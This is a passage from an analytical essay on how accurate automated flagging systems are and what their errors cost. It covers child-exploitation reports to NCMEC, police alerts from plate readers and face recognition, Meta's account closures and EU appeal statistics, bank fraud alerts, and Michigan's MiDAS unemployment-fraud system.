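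Congress raised these fines from $150,000 and $300,000 in the 2024 REPORT Act, which also extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement (luring a child for sexual purposes). Madeleine Dean, one of the sponsors in the House, told colleagues that it would "encourage much greater reporting" (Congressional Record, 2024). Trafficking reports from online platforms did rise, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC sees this as a more realistic picture of how many children traffickers exploit online. Better reporting of real cases must explain part of the rise, since companies previously had no duty to report trafficking, but nobody has published how many of the new reports were true.

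The threshold formula shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a company expects to lose $1,000 by staying silent about a real case, after allowing for the small chance that anyone prosecutes, and an automated report costs it one cent. Its best policy is then to report anything with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being real. A $1 charge for each false report would raise its threshold to 0.1%, which Amazon's matches would still have passed. A $10 charge would raise the threshold to 1%, and Amazon would have had to check its matches before reporting them. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that even a modest charge would change what large senders do.

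Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal law for the company's over-reporting after state officials had called many of its tips "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). His explanation is only partly convincing, because the law doesn't require anyone to scan for abuse, and a match with a 0.4% chance of being right hardly amounts to actual knowledge of an offence. Amazon's photo-storage service is subject to the same law, but people there verify each match before the company reports it. Amazon reported 21,437 images this way in 2025.

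Reputation probably matters as much as the fines. NCMEC complains that many companies boast about how many reports they send without disclosing how many lack basic information. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that his company reported more than any other in the industry. As long as politicians and journalists treat a large total as a sign of diligence, a company that filters its reports carefully will seem to care less.

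Unchecked reports can also create a legal problem for the police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported after an automatic match, because nobody at Google had looked at them. Other American courts have disagreed, but a careful officer may have to apply for a warrant to find out that a report is false, when a company employee could have found that out in seconds.

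### Meta's reply

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of the total. NCMEC faulted it for duplicates, violent content with no link to children, and mistakes by software that guesses whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. NCMEC also said that the police could not pursue many of nearly 1.2 million reports about enticement and trafficking. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Meta and seven other companies to respond.

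In its reply of 19 May, Meta (2026) says it was disappointed by NCMEC's account, but it concedes most of the faults and gives a cause for each. It attributes the duplicates to an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025, and the violent images to a fault in how its systems bundled files. NCMEC pointed out the problem with the violent images in late October and Meta made a first repair in December, so for several weeks people at NCMEC and in the police had to look at gore unnecessarily.

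Even a correct report based on Meta's age classifier could be useless to the police. When the software classified a self-declared adult as probably a child, Meta's reports didn't explain why well enough for a judge to approve a request for records. Police also told Meta that they had too few people to check on every user the software had classified as a child. From March 2025, Meta explained the software in its reports, added users' profile descriptions and included at least 30 messages of conversation. In December it began to label reports in which the classifier was the only evidence that the user was a child.

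Those labels are a sensible remedy, because they let the receiver decide how much weight to give the software. But Meta's letter doesn't give the classifier's precision. Meta could measure it from cases where police established the user's real age, although that would be a small and unrepresentative sample.

Meta also blames one of the problems on a coding error at NCMEC. In September 2025 the two organisations agreed on a new category for sexual messages to children that involved no aggravating circumstances. NCMEC was to treat these reports as informational and not send them straight to the task forces. According to Meta, the error sent them there anyway until January 2026, and correcting it cut the number of reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images.

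If the figure is right, NCMEC's error wasted a good deal of police time that autumn. But the error can't have begun before September 2025, when the category was introduced, and the complaints about Meta are much older. McNulty testified that she had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with the police, and that some of the problems had been going on for years even then. About two-thirds of the task forces were declining Meta's tips at the time. Meta itself also thought the reports in the 45% were unfit for immediate police attention, and had sent them because the law required it or out of caution.

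McNulty testified in a case that New Mexico brought against Meta in December 2023. She also said that reporting had improved over about the previous two years. In May 2026, however, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reported testimony from a child-protection executive about "ongoing quality issues" and about message encryption, which makes it harder to supply evidence. The state won a judgment worth $942 million, with five years of required changes (*State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). The claims concerned the design of Meta's products and misleading statements about them, so the money was not awarded for bad tips.

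In August NCMEC wrote to Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Meta had fixed a fault behind about 3,900 duplicates, Amazon had introduced human review, and Grindr had promised to resend about 54,000 reports with locations. The 3,900 duplicates are a very small share of Meta's 11 million reports, so the count probably leaves out near-duplicates and conversations split over several reports.

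The improvement seems real, since the changes are specific and NCMEC, which receives the reports, is well placed to judge whether they have become more useful. But the committee's summary gives no new figures for precision or the share of reports the police could use. Grassley credits the investigation, though NCMEC had already seen improvement at X.AI and Meta in 2025 and at Amazon in early 2026. NCMEC also depends on some of the companies it judges. Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits, and Meta helped pay for the system that sends NCMEC's reports to the police.

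### What a missed child costs

The best argument for over-reporting is that failing to report a real case is the worst mistake. NCMEC counted more than 800 reports in 2025 in which an offender had travelled to meet a child. It also knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after criminals obtained sexual images of them and demanded money. If acting on a true report prevents harm worth 10,000 units and checking any report takes effort worth 10, reporting is justified once 0.1% of reports are true, a threshold Amazon's reports would meet.

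That calculation assumes the police can act on every true report. If they can act on only one in ten, the required precision rises to 1%, and if they can act on none, as with Amazon's reports in 2025, no precision is high enough. Adding a location to true reports can therefore help children as much as removing false ones, and it doesn't risk missing anybody.

The calculation also assumes that the police have time to look at every report. Suppose a task force receives 10,000 reports, 25 of them urgent, and can open 4,000. If it can't tell which are urgent before opening them, it will reach about 10 of the urgent ones. Now suppose companies hold back the 5,000 reports they consider weakest, including 5 urgent ones by mistake. The task force can then open 4,000 of the remaining 5,000 and will reach about 16 urgent cases. Even if the filter held back 12 of the 25 urgent reports, the children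 would be no worse off than with no filter.

The result reverses if the urgent cases are easy to recognise, because the police then open all 25 first and each one that a filter holds back is a loss. The real situation is somewhere in between. NCMEC picks out tens of thousands of urgent reports, with the help of notes from the companies, but only when a report contains something to read. A company should therefore filter most strictly where it has only an automatic match and an old image, and hardly at all where a conversation mentions a meeting or a threat.

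Messages about suicide show how hard it is to set that line. In its letter, NCMEC criticises Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta answers that NCMEC had specifically asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. Both may be right, because a stricter rule for escalation was bound to miss some children. The 11 cases alone don't show whether the rule was too strict, since that also depends on how many pointless escalations it prevented. Meta has since changed its training and its rules for such reports.

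The task forces' refusals are the clearest evidence that false reports also harm children. When two-thirds of them turned down Meta's tips, they rejected real cases along with the false ones. An officer who has spent weeks on viral jokes and hacked accounts may also take the next report less seriously, whoever sends it.

### Alerts that send officers to a person

A report to NCMEC passes through at least one organisation before a police officer goes to someone's home. Some systems alert officers directly, which may leave only seconds to check the alert.

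In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam's car at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader matched its number to that of a stolen vehicle. They made Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie face down on the ground and handcuffed some of them. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle registered in Montana. The camera had read the characters correctly, but the officers had not compared the state or the type of vehicle before drawing their guns. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million. A glance at the record would have revealed the mismatch, and a system could do most of that checking by withholding any alert in which the vehicle type doesn't match.

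Detroit police did a poor job of checking a face recognition match before they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and a search using a still from the security video produced Williams's driving licence photograph. Detectives put it in a set of six pictures and showed them to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed.

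The photo line-up did not independently confirm the match, because the software had already searched millions of photographs for a face like the one in the video. Anyone comparing the pictures with the video was therefore likely to choose the same man. This kind of search also returns a list of candidates, at most one of whom can be the thief, so with a list of 20, precision can't exceed 5%, however good the software is. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would not make arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need separate evidence, such as a phone record that places the person near the crime.

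The police can get much better precision by looking for people on a short watchlist than by looking for the best match in a huge collection. London's live deployments were right about 99% of the time by the earlier estimate, and officers there also compare the person's face with the watchlist picture before they act.

In October 2025, an AI system that watches school cameras for guns flagged Taki Allen, a teenager at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, who had been eating crisps. The school district's security staff reviewed the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't know it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and found an empty crisp packet. Omnilert, which makes the system, said it had worked as intended, because its purpose is to quickly show a person a possible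 threat.

Omnilert's point is partly fair, since people did review the alert and reached the right answer. But guns are so rare in schools that almost every alert will be false. Suppose a district has 5,000 cameras and each gives one false alert a year, which would be a remarkably good record. That makes about 28 false alerts every school day. If the cameras also detect five real guns that year, precision is 0.1%. That can be good enough for alerting trained reviewers, because a missed gunman could kill many people, but it is far too low for sending armed officers to a child.

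At Kenwood, a second person received the alert before the reviewers' decision on it. A deployer can prevent that by keeping the alert with the reviewers until they confirm it, and by sending any cancellation to everyone who has already seen the alert. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response to a real gun by a few seconds. For plate readers the delay is even shorter, because an officer following a car can read the plate again before stopping it.

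## Closing accounts and hearing appeals

When a social media company closes an account, the decision takes effect at once and the flagged person has to get it reversed. On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had shut her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting her appeal, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not allow another. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports.

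### The closures at Meta

Similar complaints have come from several countries since at least June 2025. Many are from people Meta accused of child sexual exploitation, an offence it also reports to the police.

*Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) describes four such cases around Chicago. Meta closed a mother's accounts, starting with one that promoted her son's football team. It restored them after three days, then closed and restored them again. Michael Calabro, a photographer, began appealing in October 2025, without success. A television station began asking about him in November, and Meta restored his accounts in late January.

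Some business owners recovered their accounts without a journalist's help, and press attention didn't always restore access. Rachel Froio, who owns a restaurant near Boston, got her accounts back within days by following Meta's prompts. Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’: Locked out Meta users accused of ‘vicious’ act* contrasts her with Cheryl Gilson, whose printing business lost its accounts in 2024 after what she suspects was a hacking attempt. Gilson was still locked out in early 2026 and estimates she lost several thousand dollars in sales. When WRTV, an Indianapolis station, asked Meta about Christina Hodgeson, who owns three restaurants, strangers were posting drama videos on her restaurants' page. The videos disappeared after the station's questions, but Hodgeson stayed locked out.

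The closures are well documented, and Meta's decision to restore some of the accounts suggests that it got those cases wrong. Reporters tend to choose sympathetic cases, so their stories can't show how common such mistakes are, but they are better evidence about appeals. When a person appeals for months without success and then gets the account back after a reporter calls, Meta missed something during the appeal that it was able to find after the call.

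It is less certain that AI caused the closures. Meta didn't answer when Knowles's station asked whether it used AI to look for violations. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that when *The New York Times* raised five wrongly closed accounts with Meta, a spokesman replied that the company's older tools had closed all five. One seems to have belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, the flag was correct about the material, but Rodney wasn't the one who posted it.

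Nobody outside Meta knows how many account closures were wrong. More than 64,000 people have signed a petition about them, but some may not have lost an account themselves, and many people who did will never have seen it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a closed account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* gives a total of "thousands", but an AI system wrote that summary from press coverage.

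WRTV reports that Meta acted on 4.6 million pieces of content under its child exploitation rules in the first quarter of 2025 and 9.9 million in the fourth. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also discloses a bug that more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. Meta doesn't say which rules the bug affected or whether it caused any accounts to be closed, so it may be unrelated to the complaints.

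### Testing Meta's claim about its new tools

In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the company's enforcement during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside reviewers. It also promised that people would still make the final decision when somebody appeals against a closed account. But by June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). "Review requests" may include first decisions as well as appeals, so this doesn't prove that Meta broke its promise. Ault's experience is harder to reconcile with the promise, because she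 could reach only chatbots.

Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful closures, and human reviewers close 1,000 accounts, 900 of them correctly, the new tools would close 990 correctly and 87 wrongly. That is a precision of 91.9%, just above the 91% threshold for a sanction without review. If the human reviewers had been right in only 800 cases, the tools' precision would be 83.5%. Meta hasn't published its human reviewers' precision.

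"Mistakes" might also include violations that reviewers miss. Suppose human reviewers catch 700 of 1,000 real violations and wrongly close 100 accounts, making 400 mistakes in total. A tool that catches 10% more violations, or 770, misses 230. It can then wrongly close 118 accounts, 18 more than the humans did, and still make 13% fewer mistakes.

To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how Meta defines a mistake and how precise its tools and staff are, with separate figures for posts, account closures and appeals under each rule. The tools and the staff would have to judge the same random sample, and a reviewer who didn't know which of them had made each decision would have to check the answers. Meta does compare the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it deploys a system. That test is sensible, but it can't reveal errors the reviewers share, such as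 blaming the owner of a hacked account.

Human staff may also be the wrong comparison. Automated tools made 97% of the closures on Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025, so most users need to know whether the new tools are better than the old ones. Meta's reply about the five accounts implies that the old tools made serious mistakes, but the 13% figure doesn't measure how the new ones compare with them.

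### Why successful appeals don't measure precision

Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly, and 50 people appeal and 30 win. A critic could accurately cite the 60% of appeals that succeeded, and the company the 3% of closures it reversed, but 20% of the closures were wrong.

Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts, 50 of the owners appeal, and 30 win. The 60% success rate on appeal is too high an estimate of the share of closures that were wrong, because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. The 3% reversal rate across all closures is too low, because most people whose accounts were wrongly closed don't appeal, and some who do will lose. Even if the company decides every appeal correctly, 30 wins and 20 losses are consistent with anything from 30 to 980 wrongful closures. The company can also lower its reversal rate by making appeals harder. If 200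 closures were wrong, and the company hides the form so well that only ten people appeal and six win, the rate falls to 0.6%, and 194 people remain wrongly locked out instead of 170.

The company can correct the 3% only with information that appeals don't provide. If 40 of the 50 people who appealed were innocent, then a fifth of all users whose accounts were wrongly closed appealed, and three quarters of those won. Dividing 3% by 0.2 and by 0.75 gives the true share of wrongful closures, 20%. To learn those two shares, the company would have to examine closures that nobody appealed. Reviewing a random sample of all closures would give it the precision directly. At a precision near 80%, about 680 closures are enough to measure it to within three percentage points.

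Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its content removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It gives no such figure for closed accounts, where a mistake does far more damage. Meta probably has the data to calculate one, because it says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish counts of closures and appeals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025. The third row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

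| Reason for closing the account | Closures | Appeals | Accounts restored after appeal | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 557,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 320,000 | 118,000 | 43,000 | 36% | 13% |
| All other rules | 2.10 million | 844,000 | 262,000 | 31% | 12% |
| Total | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23% | 0.8% |

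Fake accounts probably make up most of the first row, since its total equals about two fifths of Facebook's active users in the EU. People who create fakes in bulk have little reason to appeal, so counting those accounts makes the overall reversal rate look tiny, just as counting innocent payments makes a fraud detector look 99% accurate.

The other two groups look much worse. About 40% of people whose accounts Meta closed under "all other rules" appealed, and Meta restored 12% of the accounts it had closed. If every restoration corrected a mistake, precision was at most 88%, below the 91% threshold, and it was lower if anyone wrongly lost an account and didn't get it back. The calculation is rough because some appeals concern closures from before January. Meta also cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", which is a reason to publish a figure from a random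 sample.

In the same six months, Meta removed 377,837 posts from Facebook in the EU under its child exploitation rules. Users appealed 55,618 of the removals, and Meta restored 25,689 of those posts, or 46%. Meta can permanently close an account over a single post of this kind, so someone can lose everything they have on the site because of a mistake about one photograph. Meta doesn't say how many of these posts led to a closure.

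### What a working appeal needs

A person can contest a closure only if they know what the company thinks they did and can see the evidence it relied on. Someone other than the original decision-maker has to review the case soon enough for the answer to matter, and until then the person needs some access to the account. The Digital Services Act covers most of this. Article 17 is about giving reasons, Article 20 about complaints to the platform, and Article 21 about disputes that go to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

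| What the user needs | What the Digital Services Act requires |
|---|---|
| A stated reason | A clear and specific statement, including the rule and any use of automation (Article 17) |
| The evidence | The facts and circumstances behind the decision, though not necessarily the post itself (Article 17) |
| An independent reviewer | Supervision by qualified staff, and no decision by automated means alone (Article 20); an outside body (Article 21) |
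| A deadline | "Timely" handling of complaints (Article 20); normally 90 days for an outside body (Article 21) |
| Interim access | Nothing |

The rules on reasons and evidence are quite strong on paper. A platform can't always show a user the image that led to a closure, because the image may be illegal, but it can identify the post and say when it appeared. That would have helped Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother in Massachusetts whose Facebook account Meta closed over alleged child exploitation. She can only guess that the cause was a family photograph with her first great-grandchild.

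Platforms seem to have trouble identifying the evidence even when an official body asks for it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under Article 21, asks the platform for the last post that led to a suspension. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, by the end of which the centre had received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about closed Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, or send the user's profile description instead. If Meta can't find the post that led to a closure, its own reviewers can't have checked much when the user appealed.

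An appeal's independence depends partly on who decides it and partly on what they look at. The Oversight Board says an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision "through the same automated process, expecting different results". It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and human reviewers to take borderline cases first, particularly when one violation is enough to close an account. Running the same model on the same post again mostly repeats its first mistakes, but a different model that also has the user's explanation could give a real second opinion.

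Meta could afford human review for many more of these appeals. The 3.80 million appeals against Facebook closures in the EU come to about 21,000 a day. Reviewing them would take about 130 people working eight-hour shifts at three minutes per appeal, or about 440 at ten minutes. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026. Easier appeals would attract more fraudsters, who can also use AI to write convincing explanations, so Meta would need software to sort the cases, but people could still issue the final rejections.

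Deadlines matter less at the first stage of an appeal than later. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide users' complaints about its own actions on Facebook or Instagram. People mostly object that Meta rejects appeals too quickly for anybody to have read them. Delay becomes a problem at the next stage, because Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. A printing shop that loses its accounts in April could wait until after the graduation season for a decision, which the platform doesn't have to follow.

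The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Those exclusions are understandable, since its staff would otherwise have to handle illegal images and work out who owned an account. But they shut out many of the people in the recent wave, who face the most damaging accusation.

### How often European appeals succeed

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39.1%, according to Maynard's tally of their own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

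Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate", but the differences between platforms make it a doubtful measure of error. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions after complaints, TikTok 46.2% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. Sellers on SHEIN probably appeal when they have a document that settles the matter, while many YouTube users appeal with little evidence, so the gap is unlikely to mean that SHEIN's moderators are ten times as careless. YouTube also suspended more than 1.5 million people or accounts for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Some such limit is necessary, but it may also deter people with good cases.

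The figures from outside bodies look even worse for the platforms, but they need more careful interpretation. Maynard counts 7,770 decisions in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform, and suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage or that platforms judge themselves too generously. Default decisions are probably a bigger factor. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favour without judging the case. In the year to March 2026, it made 7,378 default decisions, overturned the platform's decision in another 1,714 cases after looking at the content, and upheld it in 1,193. Users won 88% of cases including defaults, but 59% of those where the centre saw the content.

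Even the 59% figure is a poor guide to account closures, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, the centre reviewed the content in fewer than 150 and overturned the platform in 35% of those. The platforms chose which content to send, and they may have found it easier to produce in cases they were likely to win. Most of the other users got a default decision in their favour, but these decisions are not binding and often changed nothing.

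Regulators could make these decisions matter more. Platforms that breach the law face fines of up to 6% of global revenue, and the Commission treats robust appeals as a core obligation in its preliminary findings, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). If a platform had to restore every account after a default decision, it would also have a good reason to find the missing posts.

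### Acting at once or waiting for a review

An Oversight Board case shows why platforms sometimes have to close an account quickly. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to close the account permanently without waiting for its usual strikes to add up. It criticized Meta for acting too slowly, and only after the journalist had turned to people she knew at the company.

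The threshold formula shows which cases are like this, and the cost of handling a flag drops out because a review follows either way. Let *d* be the harm that a real violator does each day the account stays open, *w* the harm that a wrongly closed user suffers each day, and *p* the precision of the flags. Acting before the review does less harm than waiting when

*p* > *w* / (*d* + *w*).

If both harms build up steadily, the length of the review doesn't affect whether the company should lock the account at once, although a longer review makes either choice more harmful. Suppose a closure does an innocent user 20 units of harm a day. If a scam account does its victims 200 units of harm a day, the company should lock it at once whenever the flag has more than a 9% chance of being right. If the flag concerns one old photograph that the company has already hidden, and the account would do only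 1 unit of further harm a day, that chance has to exceed 95%. Suspected messaging of children would justify locking the account at once, even if the flag is quite uncertain.

This formula applies to a temporary lock that ends when a person has reviewed the case. A final closure has to meet the higher threshold for sanctions. Deleting the data is rarely urgent, since a locked account can't hurt anybody. Meta told Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers, that it would permanently delete all her information and allow no further review. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes for six months after a closure, so a platform that deletes an account sooner may lose the dispute and be unable to restore the account.

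Many violations don't call for a full lock. SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argued to the Oversight Board that international human rights law requires the less intrusive measure, such as suspending some features of an account, with permanent closure as a last resort. The Board suggests a read-only mode for a set period. Instagram has no such step. Before closing an account for repeated violations, it only blocks live broadcasting, which users with fewer than 1,000 followers can't do anyway. Read-only access would let a wrongly flagged user keep photographs, contacts and messages while stopping a scammer from posting. If an account has been hacked, though, the hacker could keep reading private messages, so the company should lock everyone out until the owner proves who they are.

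Restoring an account and apologising can't give its owner back the audience lost during a wrongful suspension. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action encouraging early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity. The next day it apologised and said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles in intense bursts and had wrongly taken the account down.

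Calabro, the photographer, waited more than three months, but Meta can arrange a quick human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election that month, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally and threatened a fine of about $98,000 a day. Wallace reports that Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

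Two hours for every user is probably unrealistic, but a platform could start with long-standing accounts. Suppose a system has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If half of all new accounts are fake, about 99% of its flags on new accounts are correct. If one long-standing account in a thousand breaks the rules, only about 8% of its flags on those accounts are correct. The platform can therefore keep closing new accounts automatically and have a person review a 20-year-old profile like Ault's before taking any action against it, unless the danger is immediate.

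## Flagging fraud in payments and public benefits

Banks have a person look at most money-laundering alerts before anything happens to the customer. Software flags patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below the reporting threshold, and a bank investigator either drops the alert or files a report with the authorities. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from a single alert, investigators dropped 96% of the alerts. The true share is probably a little lower, because a report can combine several alerts.

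The survey fits the usual claim that at least 90% of alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on the website of a company that sells fraud-detection software, attributes a range of 90 to 95% to the accountancy firm PwC. Other industry estimates start at about 70%. These figures count an alert as false when an investigator drops it, which doesn't prove the customer innocent. Banks also seldom find out whether their reports were right. In the survey, the police followed up a median of 4% of them.

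HSBC has reported that a machine-learning system it developed with Google produced 60% fewer alerts and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 1,000 of the old alerts included 40 worth reporting, 400 of the new ones would include 80 to 160, and precision would rise from 4% to between 20% and 40%. Both companies have an interest in the result, and extra reports only help if the police can use them. But these figures suggest that crude rules, and not only the rarity of money laundering, caused a good part of the nine in ten alerts that were false.

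Banks can tolerate a precision of 4% because it falls within the 2–10% range calculated earlier for alerts to a deployer's own staff. The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this kind of compliance in a year. Most customers never learn of the alerts.

### When the customer has to sort it out

Card payments happen too fast for an investigator to review, so software refuses suspicious ones automatically. A 2018 study by researchers at MIT and the bank BBVA cites an estimate that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent. The researchers trained a model on each card's past behaviour and tested it on 1.85 million payments. It produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. If it caught the same amount of fraud, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent would rise from 20% to about 35%, and most refused customers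 would still be honest.

Many customers whose legitimate payments are flagged as fraud can correct the mistake by replying to a text message. The customer has to disprove the flag, but the text arrives while they are still at the till, and replying takes seconds.

A frozen account is much harder to contest. A British bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to make a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend by months. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, because a launderer would use the warning to move the money. This can leave innocent customers unable to explain themselves, because they don't know what the bank suspects.

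British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over financial crime concerns in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to data they gave the Financial Conduct Authority. The data can't show how many of those customers had done anything wrong. Since April 2026 banks have had to give customers on new contracts 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, except in cases of suspected serious crime.

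Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim. The rule protects victims, but it also gives banks a financial reason to freeze accounts on weaker evidence, since the customer bears most of the harm of a mistake.

### Michigan's ten-day deadline

A benefits agency can go further than a bank and turn an unanswered flag into a debt. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had supplied.

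When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and if they didn't, the system recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. People who did answer could get the same result by ticking certain boxes, even if they also said they had made an honest mistake. MiDAS could not assess intent. It then issued a notice, and claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they didn't, it demanded the money with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, seized their tax refunds and, if that wasn't enough, their wages.

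Many people never saw the questionnaire. In another opinion in the same case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that MiDAS went back over six years of claims, posted its questions to online accounts, some long dormant, and sometimes failed to send them at all. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her account the following May, and a year after that the agency billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

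The agency's consultants, CSG, had suggested having an examiner review each decision the system recommended, and rewording the questionnaire so that people wouldn't think answering was voluntary. But the agency's new form didn't mention that silence would lead to a finding of fraud, and the computer made about 40,000 findings alone. Under CSG's proposal, however, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier.

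Michigan later rechecked the findings, so there is unusually good evidence of how many were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an error rate of 93%, and Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, repeats the figure, but it comes from a first, partial review. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers all 62,784 findings that had not been appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Precision was therefore 15% without an investigator and 56% with one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but even the findings that went to an investigator were wrong too often to justify a heavy penalty.

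As with curl's bugs and vulnerabilities, these figures depend on the definition. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. So MiDAS may have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. But the agency accused people of fraud and charged them the penalty for it, so fraud is the right standard for judging the system.

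Some people may not have owed anything. In an interim review of cases that had involved staff, the State of Michigan (2017) found that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed. Averaging can make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they had no job.

The review also shows that counting successful appeals would miss most of the mistakes. Only 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total, went through an appeal, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of the rest. Even if every appeal had succeeded, about nine in ten of the mistakes would have been in cases nobody appealed.

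The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, which paid damages to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded most of the period when MiDAS was making findings (State of Michigan, 2022). Some claimants had by then lost homes or cars, and many had spent their refunds on the lawyers who recovered them. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

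### Averaged incomes in Australia

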